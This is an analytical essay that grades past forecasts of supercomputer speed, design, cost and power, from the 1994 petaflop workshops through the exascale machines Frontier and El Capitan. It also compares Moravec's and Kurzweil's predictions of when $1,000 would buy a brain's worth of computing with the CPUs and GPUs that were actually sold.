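In February 1994 more than 60 experts met in Pasadena, California, to discuss a petaflop computer. Sterling, Messina and Smith (1995), in *Enabling Technologies for Peta(FL)OPS Computing*, reported that it would be 10,000 times as fast as the most powerful massively parallel machine of the day (one with hundreds or thousands of processors). The experts thought it would be feasible in about 20 years. After a follow-up meeting, Sterling and MacDonald (1995) gave the date as 2013 in *The Proceedings of The Petaflops Frontier Workshop*. The first petaflop machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed the mark on 26 May 2008, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. That was five or six years earlier than forecast.

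A factor of 10,000 in 20 years means growth of 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. This is the form of Moore's law that Intel's Albert Yu used, and the experts based their date partly on continued progress in chips. But supercomputers were improving faster than their chips, because each new machine also had more chips. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (Strohmaier 1999), by compilers of the TOP500, separated the two effects. The average processor on the list was getting 40 percent faster each year and the number of processors was growing by 30 percent, so total performance was growing by 82 percent (1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82). At 58 percent a year, the fastest machine of mid-2008 would have reached only about 70 teraflops (a teraflop is 10¹² FLOP/s), one-fourteenth of Roadrunner's speed.

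The experts did better on the general form of the machine. They concluded that a petaflop required no fundamentally new way of organising a computer. Many processors would each run their own instructions, as they already did, with about a million operations in progress at once. Sterling and MacDonald added that the machine would have to rely heavily on commercial components, because the commercial chip market could invest far more than any government. They expected it to cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Roadrunner cost $110 million, and IBM built it entirely from commercial parts, according to Linux Journal's *The Roadrunner Supercomputer*. Roadrunner had about 100 terabytes of memory, well above their range of 10 to 40.

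The experts were wrong about what the processors would be made of. According to the 1995 proceedings, semiconductors would undoubtedly reach the limits of physics "long before petaflops capabilities can be achieved". The experts therefore expected a petaflop machine to combine ordinary memory chips, optical links and perhaps superconducting processors. They also thought programmers would need a new language. But Roadrunner's processors were silicon, and its nodes communicated through MPI, a message-passing standard from 1994.

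The forecast date moved back after seven more workshops. In *Findings and Recommendations from the Petaflops Workshop Series*, Sterling (1997) expected ordinary evolution to produce a petaflop machine between 2015 and 2020. Sterling estimated that a petaflop machine built from off-the-shelf parts would still cost $500 million to $1 billion in 2010 and need about 30 megawatts. In 2008, Roadrunner used 2.3 megawatts, according to TOP500's *TOP 10 Sites for June 2008* (2008). The price estimate was at least four times too high and the power estimate about 13 times too high. Sterling thought a faster route might reach a petaflop by 2007 or earlier, but it would require a "paradigm shift".

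### The superconducting machine

That faster route was the Hybrid Technology Multithreaded architecture, or HTMT, which a dozen institutions studied for two years with money from four federal agencies. *A Design Analysis of a Hybrid Technology Multithreaded Architecture* (Sterling and Bergman, 1999) reported that a petaflop machine of this kind was viable "as early as 2004" and gave estimates of 2010 to 2015 for the conventional route.

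HTMT's processors would use superconducting circuits, which represent each bit by a single quantum of magnetic flux and work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. Small circuits had already run at 750 GHz in the laboratory, and the designers expected whole chips to exceed 100 GHz. They also expected the circuits, including their refrigeration, to need less than 1 percent of the power of conventional ones.

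At 100 GHz, a clock cycle lasts ten picoseconds. A signal travels about a millimetre in that time, so the parts of a chip could not share a clock. A request to main memory would take 16,000 cycles to arrive. The designers therefore reversed the usual relationship between processor and memory. Small processors inside the memory chips would collect the data for each task and send the task to a fast processor only when everything was ready. The fast processors would switch between threads in a single cycle so they could keep working during the remaining delays. Optical fibres would connect the parts, and holograms would supplement the main memory.

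The superconducting chips were the weak point. Manufacturers could put at most a few thousand logic gates on one, while the designers were counting on a technology that might allow 100,000. The Pentium 4, a year later, had 42 million transistors. *The Quest for Petascale Computing* (Dongarra and Walker, 2001) gave the project's target date as 2010, six years later than the target set two years before, and nobody built the machine.

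There was a good argument for trying superconducting processors, however. In the spring of 2001, weeks before Intel forecast nearly 20 GHz for 2007, Dongarra and Walker expected the clock speeds of ordinary chips to peak at "a few GHz" within ten years, mainly because of power. They were right about clock speeds, but wrong to expect that this would make superconducting processors a promising basis for petaflop machines.

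Dongarra and Walker also described a much less adventurous design by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. Stevens extrapolated conventional technology to 2010, and his design came very close to Jaguar, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory machine that led the TOP500 in November 2009.

| | Stevens's forecast for 2010 | Jaguar, November 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2.5 petaflops | 2.3 petaflops |
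| Processors | 128,000 | 224,000 cores |
| Clock speed | 4.8 GHz | 2.6 GHz |
| Power | 8 MW | 7 MW |

The forecast clock speed was too high and the forecast number of processors too low by similar factors, so the two errors cancelled out in the total, as they did in Burger's chip design of 2005. Stevens's least accurate figure was the price. He expected the machine to cost about $16 million, or $6.4 million per petaflop, while Roadrunner cost $80 million per petaflop of peak speed. Even if prices had halved every year from 2008 to 2010, his forecast would still have been too low by a factor of three.

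### Gordon Bell's bets

Gordon Bell, who had led research and development at the computer maker Digital, liked to bet on forecasts. In an essay in *Talking Back to the Machine*, edited by Peter Denning, Bell recalled a bet with Danny Hillis, whose company Thinking Machines sold computers with thousands of processors. Hillis was sure that massively parallel computers would be doing most scientific processing by 1995. He lost the bet, and Thinking Machines went out of business before that date.

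Bell had also been too optimistic. He had expected a computer with 1,000 processors sharing one memory by 1989, but none was available until 1996. He concluded that parallelism was "more difficult to implement than anyone imagines".

Hillis was nevertheless right about the direction. In June 1997 a massively parallel Cray design filled six of the top ten places on the TOP500, and by 1999 no single-processor machine was fast enough for the list. Bell (1994), in *Scalable, Parallel Computers*, had similarly predicted that the 1990s would be the era of machines with up to several thousand microprocessors, each with its own memory. The bet was largely about timing, and the architecture forecast with a near deadline failed, much as Intel's plan for several processors on one chip by 2000 did.

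Bell also considered the Department of Energy's target of a petaflop by 2010. The fastest machine had just reached a teraflop, so the department needed a 1,000-fold increase. Bell expected a factor of about 100 from Moore's law, 2 from higher spending, 3 from combining the department's three computing centres and 3 from competition among suppliers. These multiply to about 1,800, and Bell called the target "possible in theory".

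The forecast got the total gain about right but some of its components wrong. Roadrunner cost about as much as the largest machines of 1997 and stood at a single laboratory, so neither extra spending nor pooling contributed. Performance rose a thousandfold in the 11 years from the first teraflop to the first petaflop. Doubling every 18 months accounts for a factor of about 160, which leaves a factor of about six for everything else, including changes in design.

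### A straight line through the TOP500

The best forecasts of when supercomputers would reach a given speed came from people who did not try to work out how to build the machines. In 1997 only one computer on the TOP500 had reached a teraflop. Hans Meuer, a founder of the list, predicted that every machine on it would do so by 2005. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) quotes Meuer's recollection that many in the audience probably "thought I was crazy". The forecast had come true by June 2005.

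Strohmaier and the other compilers repeated the exercise in 1999. They extended the straight-line trends in six years of data and expected the first 100-teraflop machine by 2005, one or two years later than the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which were paying for the machines, had planned. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 teraflops in 2005, so the trends predicted the date better than the laboratories' plan did.

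They predicted the first petaflop for "around 2009". The fastest machine in June 1999 ran at 2.1 teraflops. If the record speed doubled every year from then on, as they assumed for this forecast, it would reach a petaflop in the spring of 2008, which is when it did. At 80 percent growth a year, the rate they found for most positions on the list, it would take until the end of 2009.

They refused to forecast the design, writing that technology was changing so fast that there was "no reasonable projection possible for the architecture" of such a system. Roadrunner's design suggests that this was wise. It paired ordinary AMD server processors with 12,240 accelerator chips, which TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes as advanced versions of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The accelerators supplied about 97 percent of the peak speed. Sony, Toshiba and IBM did not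 announce their project to develop the console's processor until March 2001, so nobody could have named it in 1999.

The date did not depend on this unusual design. By November 2008 Jaguar had also exceeded a petaflop on Linpack, with AMD processors and no accelerators. Jaguar was close to what Stevens had described, and *Trailblazing with Roadrunner* calls it "traditionally-architected".

| Forecast | Made in | Date for a petaflop | Error |
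|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena workshop | 1994 | 2013 or 2014 | 5 to 6 years late |
| Sterling, ordinary evolution | 1997 | 2015 to 2020 | 7 to 12 years late |
| Strohmaier | 1999 | around 2009 | about 1 year late |
| Sterling and Bergman, conventional route | 1999 | 2010 to 2015 | 2 to 7 years late |
| Sterling and Bergman, HTMT | 1999 | 2004 | never built |
| HPCwire | February 2008 | November 2008 | 6 months late |

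All the forecasts for conventional machines were too cautious. Research funding may be part of the reason. Sterling was a leader of the HTMT project, and the case for funding an alternative design was stronger if conventional machines would take longer to reach a petaflop. Bell remarked in the same essay that predictions can help "extract large sums from the federal government", though there is no evidence that Sterling's dates were insincere.

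The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on what counts as a petaflop. In 2006 a Japanese machine called MDGRAPE-3 reached a theoretical petaflop, but its special-purpose chips could only simulate molecules and could not run Linpack. In September 2007 Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' home computers to study proteins, passed a petaflop in less precise arithmetic, largely thanks to PlayStation 3 consoles. Dongarra and Walker had thought it "not inconceivable" in 2001 that volunteers' PCs would reach a petaflop within a few years. By either measure, the date forecast by the TOP500's compilers was two or three years too late.

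### The exascale study

In the second half of 2007, before anyone had reached a petaflop, a group sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began studying the next thousandfold increase. Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led the group, which included Sterling, Intel's Shekhar Borkar and William Dally, then at Stanford. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, wrote that they had to determine whether silicon could deliver an exaflop by 2015, and whether the machine could fit into 500 racks and run on 20 megawatts.

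An exascale machine was supposed to have 1,000 times the capability of a petascale one, including its arithmetic speed, its memory and the rate at which data moved around it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2011) likewise described the aim of the 2008 exascale study and three related studies as a 1,000-fold increase in capability by 2015.

Power was the hardest constraint. Running an exaflop machine on 20 megawatts would take 50 billion FLOP/s per watt, and Roadrunner achieved 0.44 billion. A member of the group wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that Blue Waters, a 10-petaflop machine then under construction, would use 15 megawatts, so a version a hundred times larger would need 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear power station.

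The group worked out three designs. One used descendants of ordinary server processors, and another used simpler, slower processors like those in IBM's Blue Gene. The third and most ambitious, largely Dally's work, started from a clean sheet of paper:

| Level | What it contains | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 arithmetic units at 1.5 GHz | 6 billion FLOP/s |
| Chip | 742 cores | 4.5 teraflops |
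| Cabinet | 384 chips, each with 16 GB of memory | 1.7 petaflops |
| Whole machine | 583 cabinets | 1 exaflop |

The whole machine would have had 166 million cores and 664 million arithmetic units. At 14.9 billion FLOP/s per watt, it would have been 34 times as efficient as Roadrunner, but it would still have used 67 megawatts, more than three times the power limit. It would have had little memory, at 0.0036 bytes for each FLOP/s.

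DARPA's goal was an exaflop by 2015, but the group did not forecast that anyone would meet it within 20 megawatts. Kogge thought that the two evolutionary designs would reach an exaflop in "2020ish" at best, and with limited memory. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) dated the first exaflop to 2022, when the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge passed the mark. Kogge's forecast was a good one, since Frontier came only about two years after his estimate, and seven years after DARPA's goal.

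### Why the exaflop was late

The official target date for an exaflop machine was pushed later as the work went on. Participants in a DOE Office of Science workshop in December 2009 planned for 2018. In 2011 the department asked companies how they could deliver an exaflop in 2019 or 2020, still using 20 megawatts.

This time extrapolating the trend gave the wrong date too. Kogge and Dally found that Frontier arrived four years later than the TOP500's earlier trend implied, and they dated the change in the trend to 2013. The fastest supercomputer ran at 1.03 petaflops in June 2008, and China's Tianhe-2 ran at 33.9 petaflops in June 2013, a 33-fold increase in five years. The next 33-fold increase, to Frontier's 1.1 exaflops in June 2022, took nine years, as growth slowed from about 100 percent a year to 47 percent.

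For a while the slowdown was hard to see. In *The Top Trends in High Performance Computing*, Gietl and Meuer (2009) noted that speed had risen 1,000-fold every 11 years, from a gigaflop in 1986 to a teraflop in 1997 and a petaflop in 2008. They expected a 100-petaflop system most likely in 2016, and the forecast looked accurate when China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops that June. But Tianhe-2 had been well ahead of the 11-year trend in 2013, and no faster system appeared for three years, so by 2016 that lead was gone. The same trend predicted an exaflop system in 2019, three years before one arrived.

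The dates differ because the forecasters measured slightly different growth rates. A thousandfold rise takes 10 years if speed doubles annually and 11 years if it grows 87 percent a year. A single record-breaking machine at either end of the data can change the measured rate by that much.

Power accounts for most of the delay. Frontier was 1,074 times as fast as Roadrunner and used nine times as much power, about 21 megawatts, so it did 119 times as much arithmetic per watt. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every two years. To meet the 2015 goal, engineers would have needed almost the same improvement in half the time, doubling efficiency every year, when chip voltages were no longer falling steadily.

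Kogge and Dally expect the next factor of 1,000 to be harder still. If it also took 14 years, a zettaflop machine (10²¹ FLOP/s) would arrive in 2036, but they consider it infeasible at any reasonable power. Even if a 64-bit operation needed only 2 to 3 picojoules, down from about 10 in 2022, the arithmetic alone would use 2 to 3 gigawatts.

Price forecasts were also inaccurate. In 2007 NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California, estimated that a machine with a peak speed of one exaflop would cost about $750 million in 2016 and $180 million by 2019. The contract for Frontier was worth more than $600 million, including some development work. Frontier's peak speed is about 1.7 exaflops, so an exaflop in 2022 cost about twice what NERSC had forecast for 2019.

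### How the 2008 design compares with Summit and Frontier

The clean-sheet design proved more accurate than the forecast date. Kogge and Dally compared the design with Frontier and with Summit, which Oak Ridge began operating in 2018.

| | 2008 design | Summit, 2018 | Frontier, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 exaflop | 0.15 exaflops | 1.1 exaflops |
| Power | 67 MW | 9.8 MW | 21 MW |
| Billion FLOP/s per watt | 14.9 | 14.7 | 52.2 |
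| Nodes | 223,872 | 4,608 | 9,408 |
| Cabinets | 583 | 256 | 74 |
| Main processors | identical simple cores | CPUs and GPUs | CPUs and GPUs |

Summit's efficiency was almost exactly what the group had estimated for 2015. Kogge and Dally calculated that a Summit 6.7 times as large would have reached an exaflop in 2018 on about 67 megawatts. Oak Ridge could in principle have had an exaflop machine four years earlier if it had been willing to pay for the hardware and electricity. The comparison slightly favours the 2008 design, because its figures assume peak speed while those for the real machines are Linpack results.

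Frontier met the original power target, using 19 megawatts per exaflop, but it did not meet the group's broader definition of exascale. It has more than 1,000 times Roadrunner's arithmetic speed but only about 100 times its memory. Its nodes have 9.6 petabytes of main memory. The Department of Energy asked in 2011 for 128 petabytes, though that could include slower kinds of memory that keep their contents without power. Kogge and Dally concluded that Frontier achieved the exascale goals for programs that are mostly arithmetic, but not for those limited by memory.

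Kogge and Dally then graded the 2008 report's technical forecasts. The group correctly predicted that clock speeds would stay flat. Its design specified 1.5 GHz, and Frontier's GPUs run at about 1.7. It also correctly expected machines to have close to a billion operations in progress at once and to use large numbers of simple cores, each with several arithmetic units, on chips nearly as large as factories can print. It also expected memory chips to be stacked, and moving data to take more energy than calculating with it.

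The 2008 forecast was also right about the network. Both the 2008 design and Frontier use a dragonfly layout, which connects processors into groups and links the groups directly to one another. If each switch has many ports, any message needs only a few hops.

The group's biggest mistake was failing to predict the mixture of processors. All 742 cores on its chip were the same, while Summit and Frontier combine a few CPUs with many GPUs. This is surprising, because Roadrunner, the fastest computer in the world when the report appeared, already had a mixed design. The group also made its cores too narrow, with four arithmetic units each, whereas a GPU core has many more. Fewer, larger chips would have needed far fewer network connections. Kogge and Dally attribute much of the switches and power the design needed to its number of nodes, which was 24 times Frontier's.

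The group's other forecasting errors came from developments outside supercomputing or from excessive caution. The group did not foresee machine learning, which created demand for chips that calculate quickly with short, less precise numbers. It assumed that a cabinet could use at most 120 kilowatts. Frontier's water-cooled cabinets can use up to 400, though they are more than twice the size. The group also worried that, with so many parts, failures would be too frequent for the machine to be useful, but the failures proved manageable.

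### AMD's plan for 2020

AMD, which supplied Frontier's processors, had begun planning for an exaflop ten years earlier. *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to design a supercomputer node for a date nearly a decade away.

AMD's 2012 design put a node's processors and memory in one package. Eight ordinary CPU cores sat on top of three layers of GPU circuits, with 128 gigabytes of stacked memory beside them. The processors had a combined speed of 12 teraflops, so an exaflop would take at least 83,334 nodes. No machine runs at full efficiency, so AMD expected to need more than 100,000, which left at most 200 watts for each under the 20-megawatt limit.

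AMD correctly predicted that GPUs would do most of the arithmetic and would use stacked memory. It had inside knowledge of both, because it had launched a chip combining a CPU and a GPU in 2011 and was already developing its first GPU with stacked memory, which reached the market in 2015. AMD also predicted that chipmakers would be using a 10-nanometre process by 2019 or 2020, and Frontier's GPUs, made slightly later, use a 6-nanometre process.

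The more speculative parts of the plan did not make it into Frontier. AMD had wanted to add slower, cheaper memory that keeps its contents without power, and use it for rarely used data. It asked Department of Energy programmers which data their programs used most. Their answers were often little help, because the processor's caches already held much of that data, so it hardly mattered where the main copy was. AMD removed this memory from the design in 2014, along with the optical links that would have connected it. Processing inside memory, which Berkeley had proposed in 1997 and the HTMT group in 1999, was again not ready in time.

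Stacking the memory also caused problems. The 2014 version placed it 16 layers high on top of the GPUs, which would have trapped their heat, and memory makers were still selling eight-layer stacks when Loh and colleagues wrote their account. In 2018 AMD moved to a larger package and put the memory beside the GPUs again.

AMD abandoned the single-package design in Frontier. Each node has one 64-core CPU and four separate GPU modules, with a combined peak of 192 teraflops, 16 times the speed of the 2012 node. Frontier therefore needed only 9,408 nodes, less than a tenth of the number AMD had expected. AMD and Kogge's group both knew the total speed required but misjudged how engineers would divide it up.

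The single package arrived late. El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, uses AMD chips that each combine CPU cores, GPUs and 128 gigabytes of stacked memory in one package, the same amount of memory as in the 2012 design.

Forecasters missed the date of the exaflop but got much of the design right. This mostly reversed the pattern of the 1990s, when the TOP500's compilers came within about a year of the right date while the HTMT group worked on a machine that nobody built. There were exceptions, since Stevens described the conventional petaflop machine well and Kogge's "2020ish" was close. The reversal is plausibly explained by energy. Kogge's group designed its machine around an energy budget, and energy also constrained the real machines, pushing any builder towards slow clocks, simple cores and memory close to the processor. The same constraint broke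 the trend that had made the date of the petaflop so easy to forecast.

The designers also had some influence over the outcome. Dally became NVIDIA's chief scientist in 2009, and NVIDIA made Summit's GPUs. The Department of Energy helped fund AMD's design work for years and then bought Frontier.

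## Moravec and Kurzweil on when a thousand dollars would buy a brain's worth of compute

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, each forecast when a computer costing about $1,000 would calculate as fast as a human brain. The exascale planners, by contrast, had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on one machine. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates combine an estimate of the brain's speed with an estimate of how much computing power a dollar would buy in the future, and only the second is a forecast about computing hardware.

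### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

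$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second} = 1{,}000\ \text{MIPS}$$

Moravec calculated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

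In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would lower Moravec's estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. But Sandberg's own estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, since one large neuron may do the work of many small ones. The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, a gap that would take about 20 years to close if price-performance doubled every 18 months.

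Moravec set the price at $1,000 because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He expected such computers in the 2020s, and in homes before 2030. In the caption to *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, a chart in his book *Robot*, he wrote only that the pace of growth would make humanlike robots possible before mid-century.

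### How much the date depends on the rate

The data table in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* ends with a 1997 Gateway PC that delivered 350 MIPS for $2,950, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 would take an 840,000-fold increase, or 19.7 doublings.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reported that the doubling time had fallen from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to one year by 1997. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, independently estimated that performance had grown by an average of 55 percent a year since 1940, which means doubling about every 19 months.

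| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | 100 million MIPS for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Moravec, late 1990s | 2017 |
| 18 months | Moravec, 1980s | 2026 |
| 19 months | Nordhaus, 1940 to 2001 | 2028 |
| 24 months | Moravec, 1950s to 1970s | 2036 |

All these rates came from real data, but the dates they imply span nearly 20 years. Moravec wrote that the machines would arrive in the 2020s "at the present rate", but the yearly doubling he reported would have produced them by 2017. A date in the 2020s requires a doubling time of 14 to 20 months. He had also noticed that his curve was bending upwards and might steepen further, but his date did not depend on this.

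Early checks supported the middle of the range. Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, put the price of hardware at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, compared with about $1 on Moravec's curve. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated that $1,000 bought 0.3 to 30 trillion FLOP/s. If one instruction counts as one arithmetic operation, doubling every 18 months from Moravec's Gateway gives 1.2 trillion for 2017, which is within this estimate. Doubling every year gives 125 trillion, which is clearly too high, and doubling every two years gives 0.12 trillion, which is too low.

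### What a thousand dollars bought in the 2020s

The next table compares AMD's top desktop processors with NVIDIA's top consumer graphics cards. Speeds are theoretical peaks, in trillions of instructions per second for the processors and trillions of 32-bit arithmetic operations per second for the cards. Prices are list prices at launch. Moravec's target was 100 trillion instructions per second for $1,000, and his table used 1997 dollars, so the last column is the fairer test.

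| Product | Year | Price | Peak speed | Per $1,000 | Per $1,000 of 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 5950X (CPU) | 2020 | $799 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X (CPU) | 2024 | $649 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| RTX 3090 (GPU) | 2020 | $1,499 | 35 | 23 | 38 |
| RTX 4090 (GPU) | 2022 | $1,599 | 83 | 52 | 96 |
| RTX 5090 (GPU) | 2025 | $1,999 | 105 | 52 | 104 |

Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) states that the RTX 3090 could perform a total of 1.1 million petaFLOP in a year at full capacity. Dividing that total by the number of seconds in a year gives the card's speed.

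The forecast came true for graphics cards in the first half of the decade if prices are adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment, the newest card still fell short by a factor of about two. For ordinary processors, the forecast was 45 times too high in 2024 with the adjustment and about 90 times too high without it. These processor figures understate the gap because they assume that all 16 cores run at top speed and complete the maximum number of instructions in every cycle.

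But Moravec's prices were for complete computers. Adding $1,000 for the rest of the machine lowers the RTX 5090's adjusted figure from 104 trillion to 69 trillion, and the newer processor's from 2.2 trillion to 0.9 trillion. Shops have also often charged much more than the list price for the best graphics cards. Even so, the forecast is within a factor of about two for GPUs, a small error after an 840,000-fold rise.

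The comparison equates instructions with FLOPs, although they are different units. Moravec measured speed with benchmark programs, while the GPU figures are peaks that few programs reach. Chipmakers also count a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, although it is one instruction. Counting it as one would halve the GPU figures. Moravec (2003) described an instruction as work like adding two 10-digit numbers, but a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits. The RTX 5090 performs only about 1.6 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more than precise enough for 10-digit numbers.

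Other conversions help the forecast. Grace used a formula that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom fitted to older computers:

$$\text{MFLOPS} \approx 2.3 \times \text{MIPS}^{0.89}$$

Here MFLOPS means millions of FLOP/s. For 100 million MIPS, the formula gives about 30 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 3090 exceeded that level per thousand 1997 dollars in 2020. The same card can reach about 140 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work. GPUs therefore met the target in 2020, met it around 2025, or are still far short, depending on how one counts computing power.

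The original retina calculation is a good reason to prefer GPUs for the comparison, because finding edges at a million points means repeating the same few steps across an image, which GPUs do well. It is less clear that the rest of the brain's work could be split among processors as easily. Moravec assumed that this work would take about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina's, but he did not say how many processors could share it.

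Moravec's forecast for memory failed on either kind of chip. He observed that computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and expected a brain-scale machine to need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, by the same rule. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. A home computer can hold 100 terabytes on hard disks, but disks are far too slow to serve as working memory.

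### What was supposed to keep the trend going

Moravec knew that many engineers expected progress in chips to slow down. He pointed out that they had issued similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about three microns across, and that manufacturers had then solved the problems with techniques that already existed in laboratories. He expected this to happen again because the industry had so much money at stake.

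Moravec expected conventional chips to improve for another decade or so, with features shrinking below 0.1 microns and "multiprocessor chips with over 100,000 MIPS". That was a good forecast. Intel had reached 0.045 microns by the end of 2007, and its Core i7-980X of 2010 ran at about 80,000 MIPS.

Moravec expected new components to start taking over towards the end of that decade. Single-electron transistors switch by moving electrons one at a time, and quantum dots are tiny islands of material that confine a few electrons. Moravec wrote that these devices work better as they shrink, because they use the wave behaviour of electrons that interferes with ordinary transistors. At about 0.01 microns they would work at room temperature, with more than a thousand times the density of 1998 chips and possibly a thousand times the speed. He also described single-molecule switches, which might pack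 a billion times more circuitry into a given volume, but he did not think humanlike robots would need them.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil similarly expected three-dimensional circuits to take over from flat silicon chips by about 2020. He considered carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms) the leading candidate for building them.

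None of these devices does the arithmetic in mainstream computers. The RTX 5090 has 92 billion silicon transistors, which work on the same principle as those of the 1990s, though manufacturers have changed their shape and materials to reduce leakage. Kurzweil was partly right about three-dimensional chips, since flash memory now has hundreds of layers and AI chips use stacked DRAM. But processors still have essentially one layer of transistors. Most of their extra speed came from thousands of arithmetic units working at once, which GPUs began doing for general calculation in 2006.

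Moravec had a chance to foresee this in the 1998 discussion, when the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialised hardware might reach human-level speed sooner than general-purpose computers. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example, but thought "even there the advantage may be fleeting", because ordinary processors had already taken over the work of modem chips.

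Moravec had used the kind of machine he expected to disappear. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Moving data between them took so long that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop computer. His conclusion was sensible at the time, but the hardware that fulfilled his forecast of computing power descended from that kind of machine.

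### Moravec's earlier and later dates

The 1998 forecast was one of a series. Moravec reviewed the earlier ones in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and the table lists them with what happened.

| Made in | Brain's speed, operations per second | Machine | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 | nobody paid for it |
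| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | supercomputer | about 20 years later | 1997 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | 2017 on a GPU |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer | 2020s | about 2022 to 2025 on a GPU |

The first date depended on a project as large as the Apollo programme, and no such project took place. The 1988 forecasts are from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Virginia Tech met the first of them with 1,100 Macintosh computers, which together cost about $6 million. The second came true, counting only the graphics card and not the rest of the computer, when NVIDIA began selling the GTX 1080 Ti for $699, with a peak of about 11 trillion operations per second. Moravec later remembered the 1988 price as $10,000, but readers who quote the book give $1,000.

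Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed tenfold, because he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. His predicted date for a cheap machine that could match the brain hardly changed, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) forecast a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade. By Moravec's own account, the computers in research robots went from about 1 MIPS to 1,000 MIPS by 2003, so the forecast was only about two years early.

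Moravec later became more cautious. Grace quotes him as saying in 2009 that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS and would take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence. Moravec's figure for home computers was close to what doubling every two years would give, so his revision made sense for ordinary processors. But the hardware that would meet his original date was already on sale by 2009, when graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars could perform more than a trillion operations per second.

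### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil gave much more precise dates. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and that by 2019 a computer at that price would match the human brain, which he put at 20,000 trillion. In 2005 he halved his figure for the brain to 10,000 trillion and moved the date to around 2020. The table compares these predictions with a leading desktop processor and graphics card from each target year. All speeds are in trillions per second, and the cards cost about $400 to $1,500.

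| Made in | Target year | Forecast for $1,000 | CPU | GPU | Forecast ÷ CPU | Forecast ÷ GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2009 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.7 | about 20 | 0.4 |
| 1999 | 2019 | 20,000 | 0.45 | 13 | about 44,000 | about 1,500 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 35 | about 21,000 | about 290 |

The ten-year forecast was close for GPUs but about ten times too high for CPUs. Both longer forecasts were off by a factor of more than 100 for any hardware a consumer could buy. If GPU speed per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, closing a 290-fold gap takes about 20 years, so the machine Kurzweil expected around 2020 would arrive around 2040.

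Using less precise arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Measured with 16-bit numbers, the 2005 forecast was still about 70 times too high. NVIDIA advertises roughly 3,400 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, but that figure counts operations on four-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Even that figure is only a third of what Kurzweil had forecast for five years earlier.

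Kurzweil and Moravec worked from much the same history, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, includes Moravec's data on old machines. But they extended the curve differently, with Kurzweil believing that growth would keep speeding up. His two figures from 1999 imply a 20,000-fold rise between 2009 and 2019, or a doubling about every eight months. Doubling every 2.5 years would give a 16-fold rise over the same decade.

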